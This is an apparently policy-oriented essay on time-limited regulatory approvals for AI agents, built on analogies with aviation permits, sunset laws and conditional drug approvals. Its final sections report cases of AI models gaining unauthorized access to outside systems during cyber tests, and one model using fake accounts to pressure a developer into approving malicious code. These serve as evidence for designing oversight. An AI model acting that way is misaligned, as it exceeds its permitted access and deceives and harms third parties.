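Several of the permit's conditions apply to events before the year is over. A company that plans to fly a rocket higher or faster than an earlier flight has verified must do so over an area with few or no people. The FAA lists in each permit the design changes the company may make, and the company must ask the agency to modify the permit for any other change that matters to public safety. After a malfunction that affects a safety-critical system, the company must find the causes and fix them before the next flight. An AI regulator could copy all three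 conditions, for example by letting a more capable version of an agent work only on copies of customers' files at first.

For drones that fly beyond the operator's sight, the FAA has proposed both a time limit and volume caps. Permits would last 24 months, and companies would have to apply for new ones at least 120 days in advance, according to Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) gives the caps as 100 active drones for package delivery, 50 for demonstrations and 25 for aerial surveying. A delivery or surveying company that wanted to exceed its cap would need an operating certificate. The FAA would review these larger operations thoroughly and require a safety management system and a training program, according to its *BVLOS Fact Sheet*.

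Operators would have to report each drone's flight hours, losses of control, and any operation that causes more than $500 of property damage. The FAA could then calculate accident rates. If a delivery company flew 100 drones for five hours a day each, it would log 365,000 hours over a two-year permit. If it had no serious accidents in that time, its true rate of serious accidents would probably be below one per 120,000 hours.

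The FAA's Part 108 drone rule was still not final on December 3, 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the rule had been under White House review since July 10 and that Congress had set a deadline of December 7. The FAA had already published the proposal about 11 months late, in August 2025. DLA Piper notes that an executive order had also called for a final rule by April 2026. Neither missed deadline brought the rule into force. A regulator could also be this late in deciding on a renewal, so a company's approval needs to state what happens if it expires before the regulator decides.

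### When to apply, and what happens if the regulator is late

The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required rocket companies to apply for renewal at least 60 days before a permit expired, or 90 days before a license did. The 60-day deadline gave a company with a one-year permit about ten months to fly before its application was due. The same deadline would leave a developer with a 90-day AI approval only a month before it had to apply.

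For temporary air transport authorizations, the eCFR sets a general 60-day deadline and lets applicants request a new term of a different length. This is useful when a regulator set a short first term because it knew very little.

Zoox's exemption continues while a timely renewal application is pending, which is typical of US law. A special permit to transport hazardous materials also continues in that case if the application is complete, according to J. J. Keller's *Application for renewal*. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies, has a similar general rule for licenses that cover continuing activities. If Congress wanted an AI approval to end on its expiry date even with a renewal application pending, it would probably have to write that into the law.

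The hazardous materials rules also require a permit holder that has made no shipments since the last renewal to justify why it still needs the permit. The same requirement would suit an AI system with few users, since another term may produce no more evidence than the last one.

If an approval lapses whenever the regulator is late in deciding on renewal, a company with an excellent record can lose its business because of the regulator's backlog. But if the approval continues, the public bears the risk of the delay. At the stage 2 limit of 220,000 sessions a day, an agent that destroys files once in 100,000 sessions does about $11,000 of damage a day. The plan's rule for moving down a stage after six harmful sessions would stop this within days, but only if the rule stays in force while the renewal is pending.

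As a compromise, the default could depend on who is late. The approval would lapse if the company missed its deadline, but continue at the previous stage's daily limit if the regulator missed its own. For the office agent, returning to that limit would cut exposure by 90 percent without shutting the service down.

### The record of laws that expire

Legislatures have used sunset clauses for decades, and legal scholars have made a good theoretical case for them. Gersen (2007) argues in *Temporary Legislation* that legislators can respond to a new problem with a temporary law and correct their mistakes once they know more. Such a law may be easier to pass, but legislators have to spend political effort on it again later.

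Listokin (2008), in *Learning Through Policy Variation*, explains why a risky policy can be worth trying if the government can reverse it. Suppose a safe policy is worth 1 a year for ten years, or 10 in all. A risky policy is equally likely to be worth 10 a year or −10 a year, so its average value is zero if nobody can end it. If the legislature ends a failed policy after two years, the value rises to

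0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 20 = 40

But if the legislature renews a failed policy for the remaining eight years with probability r, the value is 40 − 40r, which is less than the safe policy's value when r is above 75 percent.

*Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (Ranchordás, 2014) distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental legislation, which tries out a rule on a limited scale to evaluate it. Many sunset laws have set an expiry date without conducting a real experiment.

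In 1976, Colorado became the first US state to pass a general sunset law, and about 35 others followed within a few years. These laws scheduled agencies and licensing boards to close unless the legislature reviewed and renewed them. The boards that legislatures abolished were mostly small or inactive. About a dozen states later repealed or suspended their sunset laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of time and money for what they achieved.

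Texas has kept its sunset system since 1977. A commission of ten legislators and two members of the public, with its own full-time staff, reviews each agency about every 12 years. Texas has abolished roughly 40 agencies outright and about 50 more by transferring their work elsewhere. Most agencies survive, but the legislature often follows the commission's advice to change how they operate. The share of agencies refused renewal would therefore understate the effect of the reviews if used alone.

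Expiry dates can also give politicians leverage over unrelated matters. In 2017 the Texas legislature ended its regular session without passing a bill to prevent several agencies from expiring, including the board that licenses doctors. The lieutenant governor had used the bill to press for a special session on other issues, and the governor called one. If Congress had to vote on each renewal of an AI approval, politicians could use the same tactic, which is a reason to leave individual renewals to an agency.

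Congress has had similar trouble with surveillance powers. The Patriot Act of 2001 set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. It then extended the other two provisions four times between 2009 and 2011, once for only three months.

The 2015 review went differently. Two years earlier, Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had revealed that the government was using one of the provisions to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. An independent oversight board then found no case in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorized the program. The provisions lapsed on June 1, and the next day Congress restored them in an act that ended bulk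 collection. They lapsed again in March 2020 after the two houses failed to agree on a renewal, although the government could still use them in investigations that had already begun.

The change in 2015 happened because legislators had evidence from people who did not run the program, and a workable replacement to vote for. The expiry date alone doesn't explain it, since the same powers had come up for renewal several times before. Texas has some of the same advantages, because its staff investigate agencies independently and give legislators specific changes to consider. Legislators are much more likely to renew a program unchanged when the only detailed evidence comes from the organization seeking renewal. People who have come to depend on the program add to the pressure to renew it.

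### How long an AI approval should last

AI changes much faster than state agencies or aircraft do. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. METR tests mostly software tasks and measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to do it.

| Length of approval | Growth in task length over that time |
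|---|---|
| 90 days | 1.8-fold |
| 200 days | 3.5-fold |
| 1 year | 10-fold |
| 2 years | 100-fold |

A two-year approval for one fixed model could easily outlast demand for it, since most customers would have moved to something better. If the approval covered a product that the developer kept updating, the early evidence would come from a system very different from the one up for renewal.

A very short term has the opposite problem. The regulator can estimate the minimum by adding up the steps that have to happen before a decision. For the office agent in stage 2, allowing two weeks to build up to the daily limit and two weeks to write the application, this gives:

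| Step | Days if no session is harmful | Days if two are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Build up to the daily limit | 14 | 14 |
| Complete the required sessions | 30 | 77 |
| Wait for late reports | 30 | 30 |
| Write the application | 14 | 14 |
| Review by the regulator | 60 | 60 |
| **Total** | **148** | **195** |

With a 90-day term, the regulator would have only two days to review a perfect record, and the evidence on an agent with two harmful sessions would still be incomplete. A term of about 200 days is long enough for both cases. The review is the easiest step to shorten. If the regulator receives data throughout the trial and checks it as it arrives, it might need only 20 days at the end, cutting the total to 108 days for a perfect record and 155 days for an agent with two harmful sessions.

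Even then, the evidence ages while people wait for reports and decisions. Under the 60-day review, the newest sessions in the application are 104 days old by the time the approval ends. At the pace METR has measured, the best models can by then handle tasks almost twice as long as they could when those sessions took place.

Short terms also create more work. If a regulator supervises 200 products, 90-day terms require about 810 decisions a year, 200-day terms about 365, and two-year terms 100. State legislatures struggled with far fewer reviews than 810 a year. A regulator with too few staff would probably renew most approvals without examining them.

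### Ending on a date, after a set amount of use, or after a change

| The approval ends | Main advantage | Main weakness | Aviation example |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date | Everyone can plan for it | Takes no account of use or changes | One-year rocket permit |
| After a set amount of use | The review comes sooner if exposure grows faster | A little-used system may never reach it | 25 to 40 hours of test flights |
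| When the system changes too much | The evidence stays relevant | Somebody has to detect the change | Light-sport certificate |

An approval that ends after a set amount of use can run out before the regulator finishes reviewing the next application. The stage 2 cap is 20 million sessions. Even if starting up and writing the application used no sessions, an agent with a clean record would use 6.7 million to produce its evidence and another 6.6 million during the 30-day wait for late reports. The remaining 6.7 million would last only 30 days at the full daily limit. If the review takes 60 days, the agent has to stop halfway through it despite its clean record. The company could avoid this by halving the agent's daily use once it has applied.

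Ending an approval when the agent's capability changes addresses METR's finding most directly. When it approves an agent, the regulator could measure the length of task the agent can handle, and require a new approval once that length doubles. A developer that kept pace with the best models would reach this point after about 110 days. A developer whose agent had no harmful sessions could apply by day 88, but one whose agent had two would need 135 days. The second developer would have to hold back its more capable versions until it had finished the trial.

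Holding back new versions for a whole 200-day term would leave the agent handling tasks only about 29 percent as long as the best models can, a serious disadvantage in a competitive market. A looser trigger, such as a fourfold increase in task length, would take about 220 days to reach. But if customers then gave the agent tasks four times as long, each session would offer more opportunities to destroy a file. A rate of 1 harmful session in 1 million could become 1 in 250,000 even if the agent was no more careless per hour. The regulator could correct for this by counting agent-hours instead of sessions.

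METR also finds that capabilities are getting harder to measure, so a regulator shouldn't rely on a capability trigger alone. Such a trigger might also miss updates that matter for other reasons, such as new tools or weaker safeguards. A sensible rule for the office agent would end the approval after 200 days, after 20 million sessions, or when the length of the tasks it can complete doubles, whichever comes first. The date covers agents that few people use, the session limit covers rapid growth in use, and the capability limit covers updates that make the evidence out of date.

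Software is easier to roll back than aircraft. If an update exceeds the capability limit, the developer can usually return customers to the approved version within hours. Rollback can therefore be the default after a capability change, as long as the developer keeps fixing security flaws in the approved version. A fixed expiry date needs a different default, because no version remains approved after that date.

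### Shutting the system down

A refusal is easier to carry out if the regulator has already planned the shutdown. Texas gives an abolished agency up to a year to finish its business. A year is far too long for an AI system that does serious harm, but customers may need a few weeks to move their work elsewhere.

Suppose the regulator refuses to renew the office agent. The company stops accepting new customers at once, halves the daily limit each week, and switches the agent off after four weeks. At the stage 2 limit, this allows another 1.4 million sessions. If the agent destroys files once in 100,000 sessions, it will do about $72,000 of further damage. The delay is worthwhile if stopping immediately would cost customers more than that, for example because the agent was halfway through their payroll. But if the regulator refused renewal because a single session had done catastrophic damage,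 the agent should stop at once.

The approval should specify which tasks may continue during those four weeks. An exception for existing work can preserve a great deal, as with the surveillance provisions that lapsed in 2020, because some investigations last for years. The agent's exception could cover tasks that customers had already started, but not recurring ones, which could continue indefinitely. The company should also keep its logs and a copy of the model after the shutdown, so that investigators can find out what went wrong and check any later version for the same fault.

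## Requiring the missing evidence after approval, as drug regulators do

When a limited approval comes up for renewal, the regulator can decide well only if the company has run the right study in the meantime. Since the early 1990s, drug regulators have let a company sell a promising drug on early data, on the condition that it runs a confirmatory study to find out whether patients benefit.

The early data usually concern a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as a scan or laboratory result that stands in for what patients care about. A cancer trial can show within months that tumors shrink, but may need years to show that patients live longer. The regulator accepts the surrogate if it is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, note that the early trials are also often small and lack a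 control group. Approving drugs on this evidence gets them to patients years sooner, but some patients take a drug that doesn't work.

An AI regulator would make a similar bargain if it approved a system on test scores and a short trial, then waited for data from wider use. The United States, the European Union and Japan set different terms for drugs, and they differ most in what happens when the evidence does not arrive.

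### The United States sets no expiry date

Under accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992, a drug stays on the market, even if its confirmatory study is late, until its maker gives up the approval or the agency withdraws it. FDA Law Blog's *When Is a Confirmatory Trial Underway or Conducted with Due Diligence Enough* (2025) points out that the agency has long had the power to withdraw a drug whose maker does not pursue the study with due diligence. But a company could demand a formal hearing, which might take years.

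Congress changed the rules in December 2022. The FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory study under way before approval, or to start it within a set time afterwards. By the approval date, the agency must set the study's conditions, which may include enrollment targets and milestones. Companies report on progress about every six months. To withdraw a drug, the FDA must give notice, offer the company a meeting and a written appeal, and take public comments, but it no longer has to hold a hearing.

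Because "under way" could mean very little, FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) proposes a definition. The company must have started enrolling patients, the study must have a realistic completion date, and the company's progress and plans must give good reason to expect the study to finish on time. This guidance was still a draft in May 2026. RAPS's *Accelerated approval FDA revises guidance* reports that, under a related draft, the FDA will not consider accelerated approval if an adequate confirmatory study isn't feasible.

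### The European Union decides again every year

A conditional marketing authorization in the EU lasts one year. It comes with "specific obligations", which are studies that the company must complete by stated dates. Each year the company reports on them and applies for renewal, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) reassesses the drug's benefits and risks. The application is due six months before the authorization expires, so the company first applies only six months after approval. The authorization remains valid while the decision is pending.

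Annual renewal gives regulators many chances to end a conditional authorization, but they revoked or suspended none of the 30 that the EMA counted in its review of the first decade, 2006 to 2016. Eleven had become standard authorizations, after about four years on average, 17 were still conditional, and companies had withdrawn two for commercial reasons.

In 2014, the EU granted a one-year, renewable conditional authorization to Translarna, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Two later trials missed their main goals. The EMA's scientific committee recommended against renewal in September 2023, but the European Commission asked it to reconsider, and the authorization did not end until March 2025, more than ten years after it was granted.

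Regulators acted faster on the cancer drug Blenrep. Its confirmatory trial failed in November 2022, the committee recommended against renewal in September 2023, and the Commission agreed in early 2024. Blenrep returned to the European market in 2025, in combination with other drugs, after new trials succeeded, so a refusal can be less final than companies fear.

### Japan sets a fixed term

Japan has a separate scheme for regenerative medicine, meaning products made from cells, tissues or genes. Cells vary from person to person, which makes large trials slow. PMDA, Japan's drug review agency, applies rules that let the health ministry approve such a product for up to seven years if early data suggest that it works.

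The company must in principle track every patient, and it must apply for full approval before the term ends. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Handling of the Conditional and Time-Limited Approval for Regenerative Medical Products* (2025) sets out the details. The ministry can extend the term by up to three years. If the company applies in time, the approval continues until the ministry decides. If the company drops its application, PMDA still reviews the data and publishes its report, so the company can't hide a bad result by withdrawing.

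The first refusal, in July 2024, was for HeartSheet, sheets of muscle cells that surgeons place on a failing heart. Japan had approved it in 2015 for five years. Signing up hospitals and patients took longer than expected, so the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare added three years. According to the ministry's *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2024), the company compared 49 treated patients with 102 others with similar heart disease.

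In the HeartSheet study, 20 percent of the treated patients died, compared with 28 percent of the others, but the treated patients were about ten years younger on average. After adjusting for age and health, the company estimated that treated patients died of heart disease at 1.9 times the rate of the others. The plausible range was 0.8 to 4.4, so the study provided no evidence of the large benefit the company had expected, though it did not show that HeartSheet was harmful.

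On another measure, HeartSheet seemed to work well. Six months after treatment, 29 percent of treated patients still had severe symptoms, compared with 73 percent of the others. But everyone knew who had received the treatment, and scans of heart function showed no such advantage. HeartSheet failed because the company and the regulator had agreed in 2015 to judge it on deaths from heart disease. It might have passed if the ministry had let the company choose its measure once the results were in.

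Approval for a second product, the gene therapy Collategene, lapsed in June 2024. Its maker withdrew its application for full approval after data from patients failed to reproduce the results of earlier trials. A third product, the stem cell treatment Stemirac for spinal cord injury, may become the scheme's first success. A ministry panel backed its full approval on October 15, 2026, though formal approval still had to follow, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *脊髄損傷の再生医療製品「ステミラック注」、本承認を部会が了承 条件・期限付き承認から初*.

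Stemirac's original approval was based on 13 patients at one hospital. Twelve improved, but there was no control group. Some people with spinal injuries improve without the treatment, so the later study compared 90 treated patients with 179 others. The company applied six weeks before its seven-year term ended, which suggests the deadline had some effect. But the panel met in private, and three days later neither the ministry nor the company had published the study's results, so outsiders could not yet check whether the new evidence was stronger than the original evidence.

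Five more products are still collecting evidence. The approval dates come from PMDA's *List of Approved Regenerative Medical Products* (2026) and from 春夏冬.

| Product | Condition | First approved | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeartSheet | Heart failure | September 2015 | Refused, July 2024 |
| Stemirac | Spinal cord injury | December 2018 | Panel backed full approval, October 2026 |
| Collategene | Ulcers from blocked arteries | March 2019 | Lapsed, June 2024 |
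| Delytact | Brain tumors | June 2021 | Pending |
| Akuugo | Paralysis after brain injury | July 2024 | Pending |
| Elevidys | Duchenne muscular dystrophy | May 2025 | Pending |
| RiHEART | Heart failure | March 2026 | Pending |
| Amchepry | Parkinson's disease | March 2026 | Pending |

Two of the first three products to receive a decision failed to convert, so renewal does not appear to be automatic. Three cases are too few to conclude more.

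RiHEART, a product made of heart muscle cells grown from stem cells, will have an easier test than HeartSheet did. Japan approved it after a trial of eight patients. The health insurance council, 中医協 (2026), describes a follow-up study of 75 patients, which will measure how many take up more oxygen during exercise after a year and have hearts that are no more enlarged. In the HeartSheet study, average oxygen uptake also rose over the first year among the treated patients who were tested, but HeartSheet still failed. A company can therefore complete the study required of it without showing whether its treatment works.

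### How many drugs convert, and how many help

Cancer drugs account for most US accelerated approvals, so researchers know most about them. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, JAMA, 2024) gives the most careful count. It follows 46 approvals granted from 2013 to 2017, early enough for each confirmatory study to have had at least five years, and counts each use of a drug separately. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, and ten had been withdrawn. According to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), the other seven were still in trials after a median of 6.3 years.

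Studies of longer periods found similar results. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* covers cancer approvals from 1992 to 2022, and *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* covers drugs of every kind.

| Approvals | Number | Converted | Withdrawn | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cancer drugs, 2013–2017 | 46 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
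| US cancer drugs, 1992–2022 | 166 | 61% | 18% | 20% |
| All US drugs, 1992–2021 | 278 | 50% | 12% | 38% |
| All EU drugs, 2006–2016 | 30 | 37% | 7% | 57% |

The last two rows include many recent approvals, which partly explains why so many were undecided.

A drug can be converted to regular approval without proof that it helps patients. In the JAMA study, only 20 of the 46 approvals, or 43 percent, led to evidence that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. Even that share may be too high, according to OncLive's *In 5 Year Span of FDA Accelerated Approvals in Cancer*, because the researchers relied on published results. The FDA often accepts another surrogate as confirmation, such as the time before a tumor grows again. Of 48 conversions that Liu and colleagues examined, 29 relied on surrogates, according to Maestro Database's *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of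 cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (2024).

These numbers allow a rough estimate of the learning gap, meaning how much more often products stay on the market if their evidence is good. Suppose good evidence means longer or better life, and none of the ten withdrawn drugs had it. All 20 drugs with good evidence then stayed on the market. So did 16 of the other 26, because the FDA converted nine without such evidence and seven were still in trials. The gap is

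100% − 62% = 38 percentage points

The gap rises to 59 points if every conversion counts as good evidence, but that measure uses the FDA's own decisions to judge the FDA. On either measure, the agency responded to evidence. The main problem was missing or weak evidence, since the drugs that clearly failed were usually withdrawn eventually.

Withdrawals also seem to be getting faster. AACR reports that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 across the approval years the study covered. Some of that fall is an artifact, because a drug approved in 2017 could not have taken ten years to leave the market by 2024. Some recent withdrawals still took a long time. The cancer drug Tazverik went on sale in 2020, and IntuitionLabs reports that both its approved uses ended in June 2026 after a safety problem appeared in its confirmatory trial.

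Confirmatory studies often run late. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general found that 104 drug approvals had unfinished confirmatory studies, 35 of them past their planned completion date. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* examined cancer drugs approved on the basis of trials without a control group. In the United States, 18 of the 67 drugs still awaiting confirmation had missed their deadline, compared with four of 78 in China. China's scheme is newer, so fewer of its deadlines may have come due.

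### Makena

Makena is a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who have already had a premature birth. In a trial of 463 women, 37 percent of those who took it gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 percent of those on a placebo. The FDA accepted a longer pregnancy as a surrogate for healthier babies and approved Makena in February 2011.

The company had already started its confirmatory trial in November 2009, so Makena would have met part of the test that Congress added in 2022. But the trial needed about 1,700 women and took until 2018. American doctors were already recommending the treatment, and few of their patients wanted a one in three chance of getting a placebo. About three quarters of the participants came from other countries, mostly Russia and Ukraine.

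The results came out in March 2019. Among women who took Makena, 11.0 percent gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5 percent on the placebo. Between 5 and 6 percent of babies in both groups died or had serious complications. The trial found no benefit on either measure.

The company argued that the trial had enrolled the wrong women. The argument had some merit, because only about 22 percent of the placebo group gave birth before 37 weeks, a far smaller share than in the first trial. But FDA reviewers could not find a clear benefit in any group of women, including those in the United States. The slow recruitment had therefore delayed the answer for years and given the company a reason to dispute it.

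In October 2019, outside advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawing Makena. The FDA's drug center proposed withdrawal a year later, and the company asked for a hearing. At the hearing, in October 2022, the advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal. The company then offered to withdraw the drug but wanted several months to wind down sales. The FDA refused and ended the approval immediately in April 2023.

Makena was on sale for 12 years, four of them after its confirmatory trial had failed. Under Japan's rules, its approval would have expired after seven years, in February 2018, or in February 2021 with the longest possible extension. By then the company would have had to apply for full approval with a failed trial as its main new evidence. If the review had taken ten months, as HeartSheet's did, Makena would have left the market more than a year earlier than it did. Japan's rules would have shortened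 the dispute that followed the trial, but not the eight-year wait for the trial's results.

### Why studies slow down once a product is on sale

Makena's recruitment problem is common. Before approval, joining a trial may be a patient's only chance of getting a new drug. Afterwards, a doctor can prescribe it, and a patient who joins a trial risks getting the placebo. Patients are less willing to take that risk when the drug has a good reputation, which makes it harder to test whether the drug works.

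The company also has less reason to hurry. Suppose a drug earns $200 million a year and has a 40 percent chance of failing its confirmatory study. If failure ends sales, each year of delay is worth, on average,

0.4 × $200 million = $80 million

to the company. A fine of $10 million would not change its mind. Now suppose the approval lapses on a set date unless the study is complete. A company that finishes a year late loses a year of sales even if the drug works, at an average cost of 0.6 × $200 million, or $120 million. The same delay has gone from a gain to a loss.

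Regulators can also use prices to encourage companies to finish their studies. In November 2025, Japan's health insurance council backed halving the profit component in the prices of conditionally approved regenerative products, according to Pharma Japan. This makes it less profitable to delay full approval, without taking the product away from patients. An AI regulator that doesn't control prices could get a similar effect from a tight volume cap, since the developer could earn much more once it finished the study and the cap was lifted.

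A cap could also help with recruitment. If more customers want an AI agent than the cap allows, the developer can choose among them by lottery and compare those who got the agent with those still waiting. Nobody has to give up an agent they could otherwise buy, because the cap already limits supply.

### What patients gained from early access

The case for early approval rests on drugs that turned out to work. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* names trastuzumab deruxtecan for breast cancer and pembrolizumab for melanoma and lung cancer, both now essential treatments. Patients who could not have waited for the confirmatory studies are alive because the FDA approved these drugs early.

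Naci and colleagues tried to measure the total gain from early access. They looked at 90 cancer approvals from 2012 to 2020 and at the roughly 179,000 patients on Medicare, the US insurance program for older people, who got the drugs before the FDA had made a final decision. They combined survival results from trials with data on use, and estimated that early access added 76,164 years of life, or about five months per patient.

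The gain was very uneven, with three approvals producing 68 percent of it. Only 45 percent of patients received a drug that trials have shown to extend life, and 17 percent received one that was later withdrawn. At least 62,000 patients took drugs that the FDA later converted to regular approval even though no trial had shown longer survival. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained.

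This is a valid defense of the scheme, but it justifies only the early approvals. The benefit came from approving a few excellent drugs early, and a regulator that refused every drug with thin evidence would have delayed those too. But none of that benefit depended on keeping the failed drugs on sale. A regulator can approve drugs on thin evidence and still withdraw the ones that later fail.

The case for approval before the evidence is complete is also stronger for drugs than for many AI products. Accelerated approval is only for serious conditions, where patients may die while they wait. If a regulator holds back an AI agent for office work for six months, customers mostly go on working as they did before.

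### Writing an evidence duty that works

The drug record suggests what an approval should say about evidence. For the office agent in stage 2, which has a 200-day term and a review that takes 60 days, the condition might read:

> Before this approval begins, the developer has enrolled enough customers to complete the study on time. The study counts files permanently lost by customers who use the agent and by similar customers who do not. The developer publishes its progress every 30 days and submits the full results by day 140. If the developer misses that deadline or the study does not meet the standard set out in this approval, the approval ends on day 200.

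Makena's trial was already under way when the drug was approved but took almost eight more years to finish, which is why it makes sense to ask about enrollment as well as the start date. A company that has already enrolled most of its participants is much less exposed to the loss of interest that follows approval. The FDA's draft definition partly addresses this by including a realistic completion date.

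The condition names a direct harm, lost files, instead of a surrogate such as the agent's score on a safety test, and it requires a comparison group. The regulator has to fix both the outcome and the comparison in advance, because in the HeartSheet case the raw death rate and the symptom scores would each have made the product look better. The approval should also state the standard in numbers. For stage 2, that would be the rate of harmful sessions that the developer has to rule out before moving up.

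An automatic end date changes who suffers from delay, as the $200 million example shows, but it can be too harsh when a study is late for reasons outside the company's control. Japan's solution, an extension with a fixed maximum, seems reasonable, but the company should have to show that it can finish in the extra time. Translarna's history suggests that a regulator should also limit how many renewals it grants without a completed study, because annual renewal can otherwise become a formality.

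Publishing a study's progress lets customers and competitors notice if it stalls. Publishing the results matters even more. Japan requires PMDA to report on the data even after a company withdraws, and that rule is worth copying. An AI developer that quietly drops a product may reuse the same model in another one, and the next regulator needs to know what went wrong.

### Where AI differs from a drug

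A cancer drug doesn't change during the roughly three years that conversion to full approval takes, but most AI products change within three months. A rule requiring evidence after approval therefore needs much shorter deadlines for AI than for drugs, and it must specify which updates the study still covers.

Cancer researchers also agree that survival matters, even if they argue about surrogates for it. There is no such agreed outcome for a general-purpose assistant that writes code, gives medical advice and keeps lonely people company. Ong, Ning and colleagues (2025) report in *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* that evaluations of language models in medicine often rely on subjective judgments, and that good results on exam questions have not carried over to real clinical decisions. The office agent is an easy case because the regulator worries about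 one countable harm. For a broader system, the regulator would have to name an outcome for each serious risk and accept that some risks cannot yet be measured well.

Diseases can evolve resistance to a drug, but attackers can learn an AI system's weaknesses by reading about them online. A study of ordinary customers might find no harm for six months before somebody publishes a trick that makes the agent delete files on command. The earlier sessions would be almost no help in assessing the new risk. To guard against deliberate misuse, a regulator needs skilled testers to try repeatedly to break the system, in addition to any study of normal use. It also needs the power to reopen an approval when a new attack appears.

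Most of a drug's harm falls on the patient, who has agreed to take it and has a doctor to report problems to. An AI system can harm people who never used it, such as the victim of a scam that it helped to write. They may not know that AI was involved, and the developer cannot tell from its logs what happened to them. Even inside hospitals, Ong and colleagues expect clinicians to underreport problems, and warn that an invented detail in an AI-written medical note can pass into later notes until nobody knows where it came from. A drug company can meet its duty by following its own patients, but an AI developer that follows only its own customers could finish its study on time and still miss the people who were hurt.

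## Gathering renewal evidence from a deployed AI system

A developer that wants its approval renewed has to show how the system behaved in use, including toward people who were never customers. It should agree with the regulator on how to show this before the trial starts, because some of the best comparisons become impossible once everyone has access. For example, the developer of the office agent in stage 2 has to rule out a rate of 1 harmful session in 1 million.

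### Write down the claims first

Evidence can't contradict a claim as vague as "the agent is safe", so the regulator and developer might agree on five claims about the office agent that are specific enough to test.

| Claim | Main source | Check on that source |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 session in 1 million destroys files | Log analysis | Incident reports, human review of a sample |
| Skilled attackers can't make the agent steal or destroy other people's files | Outside red-teaming | Records of attacks on real accounts |
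| The agent stops or asks for help when something unusual happens | Tests with deliberate faults | Logs of real faults |
| The length of task it can complete has not doubled since approval | Repeated capability tests | Tests by outside evaluators |
| Customers get more work done | Comparison with people still waiting for access | User surveys |

Evidence for one claim is often useless for another. Millions of ordinary sessions may include no skilled attacks, and tests by skilled attackers can't show how often ordinary customers lose files.

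### Collect the evidence for each claim

Logs cover every session, but they contain customers' private documents. To protect privacy, the developer can run a second AI model over the logs on its own servers. The model labels each session, for example as normal or as a mistaken deletion. The developer sends the regulator only the counts, leaving out any small enough to identify someone. Investigators read individual sessions only when the label indicates possible harm, and only after names are removed.

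A search like this can miss serious incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. It discovered that set in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident in it. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no new case as serious.

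The first search missed the fourth incident because it did not include the right records. A developer should therefore list every set of logs it holds and identify the ones it has not searched.

Human reviewers can check the automated search by reading a random sample of sessions, including some that the search did not flag. But they can't read enough to rule out rare harm. If reviewers read 3,000 of the 472 million transcripts that Anthropic's first scan set aside and found no incidents, there could still be up to about 472,000 incidents in the rest, by the rule of three. A better test is to plant 100 staged incidents in the logs without warning the people who run the search. If they find 80, the search detects about 80 percent of incidents of that kind, and the regulator can adjust the count to match.

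Incident reports can reveal harm that looks normal in the logs, such as the deletion of a file that seemed to be a duplicate. The developer should also accept reports from people who are not customers. Comparing reports with logs then gives a rough estimate of how many incidents both sources missed:

total incidents ≈ (found in logs × reported by people) ÷ found in both

Suppose the logs show 40 lost files, people report 30, and 20 appear in both. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The two sources found 50 between them, so they missed about ten. The formula assumes that the two sources miss losses independently. Inconspicuous losses are likely to be missed by both, so the true total is probably higher.

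User surveys help measure benefits and detect harms that logs don't record, such as employees no longer checking the agent's work. The developer should also survey people who have stopped using the agent, since they are the most likely to have had a bad experience.

To measure changes in capability, the developer should run the same tests on the approved version and the current one. Tests can more easily show that a system has an ability than that it lacks one. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed, and METR could not use the tasks to establish an upper limit on its abilities. If a system nears the top score on a test, the developer needs a harder test before the next renewal.

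Red-teaming means asking skilled people to make a system misbehave. Outside tests can also show how a system behaves without its usual protections. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Anthropic's model Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left the internet connection on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations. The model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

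The figure of nine out of 43 is evidence about what could happen if the safeguards failed, so it belongs under the claim about unusual conditions. It does not estimate how often the model misbehaves for ordinary customers, whose version has the safeguards.

### Set up a comparison while some people are still waiting

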